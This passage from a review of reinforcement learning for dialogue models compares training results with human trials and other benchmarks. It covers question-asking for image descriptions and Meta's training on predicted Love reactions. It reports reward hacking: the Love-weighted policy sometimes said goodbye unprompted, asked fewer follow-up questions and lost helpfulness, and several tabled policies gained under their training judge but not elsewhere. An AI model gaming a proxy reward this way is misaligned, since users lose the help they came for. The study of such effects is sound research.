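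Training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2% when a simulated user answered every question. When the models couldn't ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking questions, not from better guessing.

In the human trial, 76 people completed 456 sessions, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. Each participant saw a photograph, described it and answered questions for as long as they liked, and the system then generated an image from the assistant's final description. The trained model produced significantly closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. The time saved is reassuring because in simulation its questions had been 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, which could have slowed people down. The judge in this study only checked for specific details, which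 a pleasant tone could not supply. The trial compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show whether turn-level rewards would have done better.

A much larger trial at Meta had more mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of replies. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none trained directly on the reward model's score, the average score had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the rate of Love reactions among real users. The team then added the score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live traffic with at least a million prompts each.

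| Weight of the Love score | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The extra Love reactions came from real people, so the gain held outside training. But Love reactions are so rare that a 28% increase adds only about 28 per 100,000 replies, and some of those came from unhelpful behavior. People often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The model trained with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye when nobody wanted to leave, and both Love-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the lamp conversation, such a model might say goodbye before asking when the customer needs the lamp.

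The 0.95 correlation suggested that the reward model was an excellent guide, and it was for comparing models that had not been trained on it. However, a policy trained on the score can produce many more goodbyes than any of the earlier models did.

Other teams training models for real users also combine several signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) relies mainly on a model of human preferences and less on predictions of user behaviour, because data from live users remain noisy even after filtering. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) scores dialogue quality and compliance with company policy, and penalises length and invented facts. Its team tested the model online and sampled live conversations by hand every day.

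### How much of each gain held up

The next table compares gains under the training judge or rubric with results from other tests. A dash means the study's main results include no such test of the trained policy.

| Study | Training judge or rubric | Other judge, benchmark or simulator | People | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MICA*, 7B, against GRPO | +30.0 | +1.2 on EQ-Bench | – | Little |
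| *SOTOPIA-RL*, against SOTOPIA-π | +0.97 | – | +0.48 | About half |
| *EIBench*, 8B | +44.8 | +40.3 | – | About 90%, in simulation |
| *EIBench*, 32B | +25.3 | +13.1 | – | About half, in simulation |
| *CollabLLM* | Interactivity up | – | Satisfaction +17.6% | A benefit to users |
| Counselling without penalties, after the peak | Up | −0.30 on MindEval | – | Nothing |
| Gandhi and colleagues, judge reward | Up | Real lines less likely | Win rate from 36.5% to 0% | Nothing |
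| Wang and colleagues, chat | – | Up | 57%, against 49% for imitation | A modest gain |
| M R and colleagues | +50.5 points | Closer images | Closer images, fewer questions | A benefit to users |
| Han and colleagues, largest weight | Up | Helpfulness −16% | Love reactions +28% | More reactions, less help |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the tests measure different things. *SOTOPIA-RL* allows the fairest comparison, since people and GPT-4o rated the policies on the same scale.

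The tests with people also leave the choice between turn-level and outcome-only rewards largely open. None of them had people compare two policies trained with the same judge, one scored at every turn and the other only at the end. *MICA* made that comparison, but language models supplied both the conversations and the ratings.
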